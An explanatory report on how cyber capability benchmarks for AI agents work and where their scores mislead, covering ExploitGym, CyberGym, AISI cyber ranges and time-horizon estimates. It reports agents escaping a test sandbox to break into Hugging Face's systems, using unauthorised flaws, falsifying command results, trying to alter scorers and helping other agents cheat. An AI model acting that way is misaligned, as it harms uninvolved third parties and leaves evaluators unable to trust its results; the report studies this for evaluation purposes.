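# Cyber capability benchmarks for AI agents, and agents that go beyond the test

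## What is being tested when an AI agent is told to hack, and what counts as out of scope?

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

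A cyber capability benchmark is a set of hacking tasks with a fixed scoring method. Developers run these tests on a model before release to learn what it could do and what safeguards it needs, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own for similar reasons. The agent being tested is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a command line, so that it can act over many steps. It attacks a running program or simulated network, and passes by obtaining something that the target's defences should have kept from it.

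### A test run from start to finish

In an invented example of such a task, a program called PicShrink runs on a server and shrinks images that people upload. The code that reads an image's dimensions has a bug. A file on the same server, which only the administrator may open, holds a random string called the flag. The agent is told to use the bug to get the flag from that server, submit it within two hours, and attack no other machine.

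The evaluator starts two isolated environments: a sandbox, where the agent works and is meant to stay, and a target, which contains PicShrink and the flag. The agent may take apart its own copy of PicShrink in the sandbox, but that copy has no flag, so the agent eventually has to attack the one in the target. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement for 898 tasks built from real flaws in open-source programs, in the JavaScript engine of Chrome and related browsers, and in the core of the Linux operating system. ExploitGym is the benchmark that the agents of July 2026 were taking.

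A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, sends it the instructions, uses the sandbox to run each command the model writes, and returns the output so that the model can write the next command. The harness also sets the limits on time and money. Wang and colleagues used ordinary coding products as harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. In their runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Codex CLI called the model an average of about 375 times per task. The transcript is the record of a run, with the agent's written reasoning, its commands and their results.

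On PicShrink, the agent would start with the source code, a description of the mistake and one malformed image that makes the program crash. It would spend most of its two hours on its own copy, watching how the program fails and adjusting the image. Once an attack worked there, it would try it on the target. If the target crashed, the agent could ask for a reset and try again. In the end, the agent would get the string from the target and submit it.

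After the run, ExploitGym uses two checks to decide whether it passed. A program compares the submitted string with the flag, and a second AI agent reads the transcript to judge whether the attack used the specified flaw, because an agent can get the correct flag in another way.

The sandbox is rarely sealed completely, because agents need to install software as they work. Wang and colleagues let their agents reach a short list of approved download sites and blocked everything else, partly for security and partly to stop agents from looking up answers. OpenAI's sandboxes fetched software through an internal server that the company ran for this purpose. A capable agent with many hours will find even these narrow openings.

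Larger tests have the same structure. In a cyber range, the agent must complete a chain of attack steps against a whole simulated network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a range that imitates the network of a research company. The agents started on one machine with a network connection and no login. Their only objective was to gain administrative control of the research department's systems. They proved success by recovering a stored form of the administrator's password, which served as the flag. The median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours.

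### From a flaw to a working attack

A headline about AI "hacking" may refer to finding a vulnerability, producing a proof of concept, or producing an exploit. The mistake in PicShrink's dimensions code is a vulnerability, a flaw that could let someone make the program do what its owner did not intend. The malformed image that crashes PicShrink is a proof of concept. It shows that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it, but the sender gains nothing beyond the crash. An exploit would be an image that makes PicShrink reveal the administrator's file.

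Turning a crash into a working exploit can be much of the difficulty. Wang and colleagues describe in detail a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 started with a five-line proof of concept that crashed only a debugging version of the browser engine. On the release version, it produced a harmless error message. GPT-5.4 still developed it into an exploit that obtained the flag. The evaluators had switched off several of the engine's normal defences for this run, and the model failed when those defences were switched back on.

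Tests differ in how much of this work they leave to the agent. ExploitGym supplies the vulnerability and a proof of concept, and the agent has to write the exploit. Zero Energy had no planted attack path, so the agents had to find the weaknesses themselves. Some flaws can crash a program without giving an attacker a route to anything valuable, and a benchmark task built on such a flaw is impossible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their set may contain some impossible tasks, since they do not have a working exploit for every task.

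### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

A model sold to the public has several layers of safeguards. Training teaches it to refuse certain requests. Separate filters, called classifiers, block dangerous requests and answers. The product may also include standing instructions, called a system prompt, and a second model that reviews risky commands before they run.

Evaluators want to measure the upper limit of a model's ability, and these layers hide it. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's default filters on, the filters stopped every attempt by GPT-5.5, 88.2 per cent of them before the agent had used any tools. The resulting score of zero reflects the filters, not what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them or for an approved customer whom the developer had exempted. The main experiments therefore ran under special access programmes for security researchers, in which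 developers turn the filters off. Similarly, AISI's *Incident Report*, on a case of unsanctioned behaviour in the institute's own tests, describes "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet.

Refusals are harder to remove than filters because they are part of the model. With the filters off, GPT-5.4 still refused to proceed in 36 cases.

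The safeguards that prevent misuse also restrain an agent that oversteps on its own. The system prompt in OpenAI's coding product encourages the agent to stay within bounds, and the reviewing model can stop a dangerous command whether or not a user asked for it. The July agents ran without either. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task, and found that a production harness and system prompt could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. These are preliminary experiments by a company on its own products, and the reduction may be much smaller in some cases. Still, they suggest that capability tests remove much of the restraint on an agent and so rely heavily on the sandbox to contain it.

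### Scope, for people and for agents

Companies have long paid specialists to break into their systems under a written authorisation, a service known as penetration testing. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out what the authorisation should contain. It should identify by network address the systems that the testers may examine, and list those they must leave alone, such as a payroll database too important to risk. It should also describe the permitted kinds of testing in detail and state the prohibited activities "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". If somebody else owns part of the network, that owner usually has to consent in writing too. The leader of the test team and the client's senior management sign the authorisation, and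 the testers take any questions about the limits that come up during the test to a named contact.

In the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), *Pre-engagement Interactions* distinguishes the scope, which defines what the testers will test, from the rules of engagement, which define how they will test it. For AI agents, it is convenient to use "scope" for both. The scope of a task is then the set of targets and methods that the evaluator has authorised, and an action is out of scope if it affects any other target or uses any other method.

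An agent usually gets much less detailed instructions than a human tester. Its authorisation is the prompt, and it may have nobody to ask during an automated overnight run. Evaluators also leave some limits unstated. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access in the tests that went wrong, and that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". Under the definition above, an action is not authorised just because the instructions don't mention it, and a human tester would be unlikely to treat such an omission as permission to attack third parties. But the omission weakens any claim that the agents defied an instruction.

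Hacking tests pose a particular difficulty because the agent faces two sets of access rules that look much alike. The agent is supposed to break the rules on PicShrink's server that keep the flag from ordinary users, but it has to respect the evaluator's limits on the run, which are often set in the same sort of software. Similar terms are also used for both. Wang and colleagues use "authorized scope" to mean the access that the target grants, so the flag is outside that scope even though they ask the agent to take it.

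Agents can also do something unexpected without going out of scope. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, a better starting position than AISI had intended. Help Net Security mentions no rule against the shortcut, and the models used it on the network they had been told to attack. This fault in the range makes the result somewhat less impressive, but it does not make the agents' conduct unauthorised.

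### Three breaches on the same task

Suppose the agent finds the dimensions mistake in PicShrink hard to use, notices a more serious flaw in the code that reads image captions, and gets the flag through that instead. It has used a forbidden method on the permitted target. This harms nobody outside the test, and the agent has arguably shown more skill than the task required, but the result doesn't show how dangerous the specified flaw is, which is what the evaluator wanted to know. Agents often do this. In the main ExploitGym experiment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 through the specified vulnerability. GPT-5.5 captured 210, including 120 through the specified vulnerability. In most of the cases that Wang and colleagues inspected, the agent had found a more useful flaw close to the one it was studying. More rarely, it had decided that the specified flaw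 was unusable and looked for new ones.

A scorer that checks only the flag would pass all of these runs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the July incident, found that the instructions limited the agents to the specified vulnerability and warned that other routes would fail. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer never checked whether the agents had used that vulnerability. A run can therefore pass even if it goes beyond what the evaluator authorised, but the authorisation still determines what is in scope.

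Suppose instead that the agent gives up on PicShrink and looks for a ready-made solution. It breaks into the server that supplies software to the sandbox, uses it to reach the internet, and enters the systems of a company that might have the answer. Both the software server and the company are forbidden targets. The breach harms people who never agreed to take part in the test, even though the flag the agent hands in may be correct. The intrusion at Hugging Face was a breach of this kind.

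The agent might also interfere with the scorer instead of other people's machines. It could falsify the record of its commands so that the caption attack looks like a dimensions attack, or try to alter the program that compares the strings. A successful case is hard to detect because it produces a false score and damages the evidence that would expose it. OpenAI reports such attempts and says that none it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR nevertheless found falsified command results in roughly 7 per cent of the 1,300 or so transcripts it analysed, though these all appeared to be small trials.

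The categories can overlap. For example, an agent that works out how the benchmark generates its flags and submits one without attacking PicShrink has both used a forbidden method and misled the scorer.

### Ability, tendency and aim

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is how often it does something when it has the chance. Suppose an agent attempts the PicShrink task 200 times and obtains the flag by the permitted route in 40 runs. That result measures capability, and even one clean success would show that the agent can carry out the attack. Suppose also that the software server is open to attack in 50 of the runs and the agent breaks into it in 5. Its propensity to do so is 5 in 50, or 10 per cent. Dividing by all 200 runs would give a misleading 2.5 per cent, because the agent had no opportunity in the other 150. A perfect sandbox would reduce the number of break-ins to zero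 for any model, whatever its propensity.

A model's propensity also depends on the conditions under which it is measured. Capability tests push a model to its limit, with safeguards off and a generous budget, so a tendency seen there may not appear at the same rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's hundredfold difference came from the harness and the prompt around the model. The rate in the test is still informative for anyone who plans to run the same model in a similarly bare harness.

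Neither number shows what the agent was trying to achieve. If it breaks into a company to find the answer to the PicShrink task, it is pursuing the flag, as the evaluator asked, but by an unintended means that nobody authorised. If it already had the flag and went on to copy the company's customer records, or kept a way back in for some later purpose, that would point to an unintended goal. The useful evidence is what the agent does once it no longer has a task-related reason to continue, especially whether it stops or turns to things that cannot help with the task. The difference hardly matters to the company, but it matters to the evaluator because fixing a broken task may remove the motive for a shortcut but would do little about an agent with some other aim.

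OpenAI's account treats the July break-in as a problem with the means used rather than the goal pursued. It also classes the behaviour as reward hacking, which is earning a high score by a route that the task's designers did not intend. This blurs the distinction, because "the set goal" can mean either what the evaluator wanted, which was for the agent to exploit a particular flaw, or what the scorer rewards, which is evidence that it has done so. An agent that sets out to manufacture the evidence is still pursuing the second goal but has abandoned the first. METR reports that some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that other agents could learn how to cheat. This behaviour is even harder to classify, because it is difficult to describe as a means to anything the evaluator had asked of them.

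## How do benchmarks turn hacking skill into a score?

Evaluators know how to measure an agent's ability better than its tendency or aim. They first tested agents on small puzzles, then on real flaws in widely used programs, and then on whole simulated company networks. A high score in one setting does not guarantee a high score in another. In 2026, GPT-5.5 crashed the target in about 82 per cent of the tasks on one benchmark of real flaws, but built a working attack in only about 13 per cent of the tasks on another.

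### Capture-the-flag puzzles

The flag in the PicShrink example comes from contests in which human hackers extract secret strings from deliberately flawed programs. These puzzles suited the early tests of AI agents because they already existed and a program can check the answer instantly. The agent receives the puzzle's files, or a connection to a small server, and has to submit the string. Wang and colleagues list two such sets among the forerunners of ExploitGym: Cybench, with 40 tasks, and NYU CTF, with 200. Both use invented flaws in fairly small programs, so they test whether an agent has a particular skill but not whether it could find its way around a large real product.

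AISI still uses short tasks alongside its simulated networks. Its suite has 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering cryptography, attacks on websites, finding and exploiting flaws, and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level tasks. A year later, AISI measured a success rate of 73 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives a slightly later comparison, with GPT-5.5 at 71.4 per cent, Mythos Preview at 68.6, GPT-5.4 at 52.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6. The 2.8-point gap between the first two means little, since Mythos Preview's own figure differs by 4.4 points between the two publications.

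An average success rate also doesn't show how the successes are spread across tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports results on SRE-Bench, a set of reverse-engineering tasks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of them in a single attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If Sol had the same 55.9 per cent chance on every task, and the attempts were independent, it would have solved 1 − 0.441⁴, or about 96 per cent, within four attempts. The real figure is far lower, so Sol must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Repeated attempts would do little for an attacker whose target resembles the tasks Sol almost never solved. For some models, four-attempt scores are also much higher than single-attempt scores, so comparing one model's four-attempt score with another's single-attempt score is misleading.

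### CyberGym: making a real program crash

CyberGym replaces invented flaws with 1,507 real ones that people had already found and fixed in 188 open-source projects. The agent receives the program's pre-fix source code and a written description of the flaw. It has to produce a proof of concept that triggers the flaw, rather than submit a flag.

The evaluators run the input on two versions of the program, and it passes if it crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one. Suppose PicShrink's developers have repaired the dimensions bug. An image that crashes only the old version must depend on something the repair changed. An image that crashes both versions gets no credit, since it has probably hit some other weakness or is too large for the server's memory. Evaluators can run this test thousands of times because nobody has to read how the agent arrived at its answer. But if the developers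 repaired two bugs in one update, an input that triggers the wrong one would still pass.

Many memory errors don't stop a program, so the evaluators also need a way to detect them. Much of the CyberGym collection comes from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds malformed inputs to open-source programs to find bugs. The OSS-Fuzz versions of these programs contain extra checking code that halts the program at the first memory violation. This makes the task easier than a real attack, because the agent only has to cause an error and doesn't have to keep the program running afterwards.

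The best models now score near the top of the scale. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports June 2026 scores of 85.6 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber (a version of GPT-5.5 for security work), 83.8 per cent for Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8 per cent for the ordinary GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5-Cyber's lead over Mythos 5 is about 27 tasks out of 1,507.

### ExploitGym: what the agent receives, and how the tasks were made

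ExploitGym begins roughly where CyberGym ends, since it supplies the crashing input. The agent also receives the source code, a description of the flaw, build instructions, and the compiled program with the target's settings. By default, Wang and colleagues withhold the developers' patch, which would show the cause of the flaw. They can also withhold other items to see how much an agent relies on them. To pass, the agent has to make the target run code with privileges that the target should never have granted. Only code with those privileges can read the flag. Each environment generates its own flag, so an agent can't pass by submitting one it remembers from elsewhere.

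Of the 898 tasks, 520 concern ordinary programs from 161 projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Most of these tasks come from CyberGym's collection. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild every program without the checking code, which halts a program at the first error and so prevents anyone from exploiting it. They also added some flaws that people had found by other means, such as reading the code. These flaws came without an input that crashes the program, so the team had Claude Opus 4.6 write one for each and checked the results by hand.

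Another 185 tasks concern the browser engine, V8. The team collected 403 candidates from the browser's public bug reports and kept those where they could rebuild the flawed version and reproduce the bug. They used only reports filed after 2024, when one of V8's main defences had become standard, so that the engine tested with that defence on resembles the one people use.

The remaining 193 tasks concern the kernel, the core of Linux. Some come from kernelCTF, a collection of kernel flaws that researchers had already exploited. The team cut each of these exploits down to an input that only triggers the flaw. Other tasks come from syzbot, an automated bug finder. The origin matters for the score because a kernelCTF flaw is certainly exploitable, at least in the conditions in which somebody first exploited it, while a crash found by syzbot may not be.

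### One task, stage by stage

The earlier example of GPT-5.4 and the browser engine shows the steps an agent must take between the crash and the flag. An automated tool reported the flaw in October 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the training data probably did not include it.

GPT-5.4 confirmed that the original input did no damage on the release version of the engine. It then worked out which feature of the input mattered and wrote a variant that made the release version read a small piece of memory it should not have accessed. After checking that the variant worked, GPT-5.4 tried to read the flag directly from the target and failed.

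Over the next stages, the model went from reading a few neighbouring bytes to reading the program's memory at will, and then to controlling what the program did. It used that control to start the one helper program on the target that had permission to read the flag. It then sent the finished attack to the target and received the flag.

Agents get no credit for the intermediate stages. An agent that learned to read all of the program's memory and then ran out of time would have scored zero, the same as an agent that never got past the first step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that a skilled attacker could turn an agent's partial work into a complete exploit. A low ExploitGym score is therefore less informative to a defender than a high one.

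### ExploitGym: the results, with protections off and on

Real computers have protections that make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. One places a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where to find them. Another detects when an input has overwritten a sensitive part of memory. V8 has a barrier meant to confine any damage to the engine's own data. ExploitGym can switch such protections on or off one at a time while keeping the program and the flaw the same, so comparing the results isolates the effect of each protection.

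In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues switched the protections off and gave each model one attempt of up to two hours per task. They then switched on standard protections and reran the tasks that each model had solved. The table counts only attacks through the specified flaw.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) | Solved again with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
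| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The two leading models score 17.5 and 13.4 per cent overall. GPT-5.5 solved about 14 per cent of the ordinary programs, most of which come from CyberGym's collection, even though ExploitGym's tasks included the crash. On CyberGym, it could crash the target in about 82 per cent of tasks. Some of the difference must come from flaws that nobody can exploit, and some from the time limit. Even so, a security team that treated every crash an AI finds as a working attack would badly overestimate the danger.

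The total also doesn't show where each model is strong. Mythos Preview solved more tasks overall, but GPT-5.5 solved almost twice as many kernel tasks. Wang and colleagues regard kernel exploits as the strongest sign of advanced ability. These exploits are difficult because other processes constantly disturb the kernel's memory, some flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and a failed attempt leaves little information to learn from. The two models solved 91 tasks in common, Mythos Preview alone solved another 56, and GPT-5.5 alone solved another 26, so someone with access to both could do more than either score suggests.

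Protections stopped most of the attacks. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of the 157 tasks it had solved without them, and GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120, while four of the seven models succeeded on none. The experiment probably overstates the effect a little, because the second run included only tasks that the model had solved the first time. Some of those first successes were surely lucky and would have failed on a second attempt even without protections. Repeating the unprotected run would have shown how many. Luck is unlikely to explain most of a fall this large, though, and the two leading models' 66 remaining successes show that the agents could sometimes defeat defences that ordinary computers rely on.

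Time and money also affect the score. The two leading models reached the two-hour limit on 24 and 36 per cent of the tasks. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours for two models, Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half-hour, but Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks without levelling off. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task, or about $31,000 for one pass through the benchmark. An evaluator with a smaller budget would record a lower score for the same model. The score also depends on how long the agent keeps trying. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, partly because it often judged a flaw unusable and stopped early.

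By September 2026, OpenAI had reported ExploitGym scores of 42.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 30.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4 per cent for the strongest version of Mythos. These scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones because OpenAI ran Astra and Sol without even the six-hour limit, though it says both are fast enough that the limit would make little difference. The announcement also doesn't make clear whether OpenAI counted every captured flag or only attacks through the specified flaw. Still, Astra's score amounts to about 380 of the 898 tasks, while all the models in the original experiments together solved 239, including the six-hour runs. Extra time alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

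### Recent flaws and unknown ones

Models may have seen older flaws in training, so they are weaker test material. OpenAI therefore built a set of tasks from 20 serious V8 flaws dated June to August 2026, across 13 release versions of Chrome. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on this set, after scoring 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a similar but older benchmark. The new tasks may simply be harder, and some may have no solution, so the drop doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised. But it does suggest that the perfect score reflected the old test more than Astra's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 per cent on the new set. OpenAI explains that the harness held it back by limiting it to 300 turns, and that it reached 11.5 per cent with fewer restrictions.

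A still harder design makes the agent find the flaw itself. In the security company Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with Sol on four levels of difficulty. Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the Easy challenges, 30 per cent of the Medium and 39 per cent of the Hard ones, while Sol managed 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither solved an Elite challenge. Sol's scores rose slightly from Easy to Hard, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Either the samples are small or the labels, which reflect a human idea of difficulty, don't match what is difficult for a model. Astra outscored Sol on Easy, Medium and Hard alike, so the improvement doesn't depend on the labels being right.

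### Cyber ranges: counting the steps of an attack

Breaking one program is rarely enough to take over an organisation. An attacker has to explore the network, obtain passwords, move to other machines and gain more privileges, with each step depending on the earlier ones. For its first cyber ranges, AISI had experts arrange the machines and their flaws into such a sequence. The agent starts with access to the network.

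AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a chart that marks nine milestones in the attack, from first exploration of the network to full control of it. AISI counts the steps each run completes and plots the average against the number of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. An agent that gets stuck halfway therefore gets credit for the first half, unlike in an all-or-nothing test.

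The count of completed steps is still a rough measure. An agent that reaches step 24 of 32 may be less than three-quarters of the way through the difficulty, since one of the last eight steps may be harder than all the rest. The number of complete attacks, meanwhile, can change very quickly. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of success at each of 32 steps and can't retry, it finishes the range in 0.95³², or 19 per cent, of runs. Raising the chance to 98 per cent lifts the completion rate to 52 per cent. Real agents can retry, and real steps differ, but the calculation shows how a modest gain in reliability can look like a sudden leap in ability, though an attacker who needs the whole chain would still benefit from the higher completion rate.

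Published completion rates rose quickly in spring 2026. An early version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 later completed it in 2 of 10. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

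Ten attempts are too few to rank models of similar ability reliably. A model with a true completion rate of 45 per cent would have about a one-in-four chance of finishing three or fewer of ten attempts, and about the same chance of finishing six or more. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could therefore be due to chance. Part of the evidence that the newer version is better comes from Cooling Tower, which the older one never completed. The results also depend on the token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and expects that the models would have gone further with more.

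AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models on Zero Energy. Zero Energy has no planned route, and so no ready-made list of steps to count, so the main result is whether the agent reached its objective. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. An unrelated technical fault interrupted GPT-6 Astra's other run.

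These results surprised AISI. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position, which may partly explain why the prediction was wrong. But if Sol had the same advantage, the router can't explain why Sol failed. AISI plans to test the next version of the range from one starting point outside the network and one inside, which would show how much the better position helps.

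Twelve successes out of twelve also leave some doubt about reliability, since a model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Once two models complete every run, their completion rates are identical, but their time and cost can still differ. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These figures give a defender a better idea than a pass rate does of how many attacks somebody could afford.

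### Time horizons

Scores on different tests have no common unit, and a percentage loses its meaning once models solve nearly everything. Time horizons are an attempt to solve the first problem. An evaluator estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, records which tasks a model completes, and works out how long a task can be before the model's chance of success falls to a chosen level. METR made the method well known through its tests of software engineering. Its calculation uses a curve of this form:

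P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and h is the model's 50 per cent horizon. If t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the probability is one half. The probability falls as tasks get longer, and b determines how steeply. Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratio of t to h matters, so going from 10 minutes to 20 lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from 5 hours to 10. The evaluator chooses the h and b that best fit the observed successes and failures.

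In an invented example, a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours, or 240 minutes, and b is 0.7. Its 80 per cent horizon is the value of t at which P is 0.8. The exponential must then equal 0.25, so 0.7 × ln(240/t) equals ln 4, or 1.386. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.980, so 240/t is about 7.25 and t is about 33 minutes. A headline could truthfully give the model's horizon as four hours or about half an hour, depending on which success rate it used. The formula also gives the model a 27 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour task. If b were 1.4 and the 50 per cent horizon were still four hours, the 80 per cent horizon would be about 89 minutes.

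AISI focuses on the 80 per cent horizon and uses its short tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that resemble those in the suite and take a human expert 16 minutes. The 16 minutes is the expert's working time, not the model's, and the estimate doesn't mean that the model can replace an expert for 16 minutes of any security job. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

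AISI measures progress by plotting the horizon of the leading model at each date and fitting a curve with a constant doubling time. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of 8 months for both the 50 and the 80 per cent horizon. The two doubling times agree when the steepness b stays about the same from model to model, because the 80 per cent horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50 per cent horizon. By February 2026 the estimate for the 80 per cent horizon had fallen to 4.7 months, counted from late 2024. With only three more months of data, the estimated yearly growth in that horizon had therefore risen from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9.

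The estimate of 4.7 months doesn't depend much on any one model, since leaving out models one at a time moves it only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI's analysis of METR's results on software tasks supports it with a different set of tasks, giving 4.2 months over a similar period. But leaving out individual models wouldn't reveal an error common to all of them, such as human times that are systematically too long for the harder tasks.

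Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and the suite could no longer measure them properly. Only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without failures, the curve can't show where success begins to fall, so a horizon of 50 hours fits the data about as well as one of 500. The token limit made the models fail more often, which kept it possible to calculate a horizon but understated what they can do.

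In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models' results reflected a faster trend or a single jump. The December results from Zero Energy point to continued progress, but they don't establish the doubling time. AISI had left its ranges out of the calculation because it had only two, and Zero Energy has no obvious human completion time to use in the formula because there is no known route through it. A new estimate would require many more long tasks and timed attempts by experts willing to spend days on each.

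## When does a cyber benchmark score mislead?

Claude Mythos Preview passed 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 17.5 per cent. This figure understates the model's skill if many of the tasks have no solution, or if the two-hour limit was too short. If Wang and colleagues had counted every flag the model captured, its score would have been 25.2 per cent, which would overstate how often it can exploit the flaw it was given. These errors don't reliably cancel out, because they arise on different tasks and affect some models much more than others.

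### Tasks with no solution

ExploitGym's impossible tasks lower every model's score. Two figures suggest how many there might be, and they don't agree.

OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever answered correctly, despite many attempts. Counting only the 700 tasks that models had solved at least once raises Mythos Preview's score from 17.5 to 22.4 per cent, and GPT-5.5's from 13.4 to 17.1 per cent.

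This correction can also mislead, because some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. The number of tasks ever solved also depends on which models have tried them and for how long. In the original experiments, all the models together solved 239 tasks, so Mythos Preview's 157 passes were then 66 per cent of the tasks known to be solvable. A model's percentage falls whenever another model solves a task that none had solved before.

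The other, higher figure comes from METR, which reports that ExploitGym's authors consider 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks impossible, which would be 269 to 359 tasks. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post, gives the same estimate, citing an emailed reply in which ExploitGym's authors said that 60 to 70 per cent of the tasks were solvable with the usual protections switched off. The post doesn't explain how they arrived at that range, but it is probably an informed judgement rather than a count, since they have no working exploit for many of the tasks.

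If all 700 of OpenAI's solved tasks had real solutions through the specified flaw, at most 198 tasks could be impossible. The paper's estimate would mean that models were credited with solving between 71 and 161 tasks that have no such solution. One explanation is that the estimate is too high. Experts may well judge a flaw unexploitable when a model can exploit it after days of work.

The other explanation is that some of the 700 correct answers exploited a flaw other than the specified one, which OpenAI's scorer would not have detected. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models obtained flags this way in 31 per cent of Mythos Preview's successes and 43 per cent of GPT-5.5's. The paper's estimate would agree with OpenAI's count if 10 to 23 per cent of the 700 tasks had been solved only this way. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's models had many attempts and a single success through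 the specified flaw is enough to show that a task is possible. Still, it shows that the paper's estimate could be right.

Different protection settings are unlikely to explain the disagreement. The estimate is for tasks with the protections off. If OpenAI had left them on, fewer tasks would have been solvable, and 700 solved tasks would be even harder to explain. To settle the matter, OpenAI would need to check how its models obtained the flags on the tasks they rarely solved.

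If the authors are right, Mythos Preview passed between 25.0 and 29.1 per cent of the solvable tasks. A claim such as "the model fails more than four times in five" may therefore be true of the whole benchmark but not of its solvable tasks. The ranking of the models is unaffected, since they all attempted the same set.

### When a model does less than it could

A score can also be too low because the evaluators didn't bring out the model's full ability. ExploitGym gave each model one attempt per task and no specialised tools for analysing flaws. Wang and colleagues gave only Mythos Preview an additional file of instructions, and they acknowledge that the instructions shared by all the models may have suited some better than others. Part of the difference between two models' scores may therefore come from how the evaluators ran them.

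Refusals had little effect on scores in these experiments. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 declined 23. GPT-5.4 passed about 6 per cent of the tasks it accepted, and at that rate it would have passed only two or three more if it had accepted them all. Refusals would lower the score much more for a model with a high pass rate, or for one that refused mainly the tasks it could solve.

Claude Opus 4.7's tendency to give up early is harder to interpret. It spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 for the older Opus 4.6. Stopping early is sensible and saves money when a task is impossible, but it is a mistake that lowers the score when the task is solvable.

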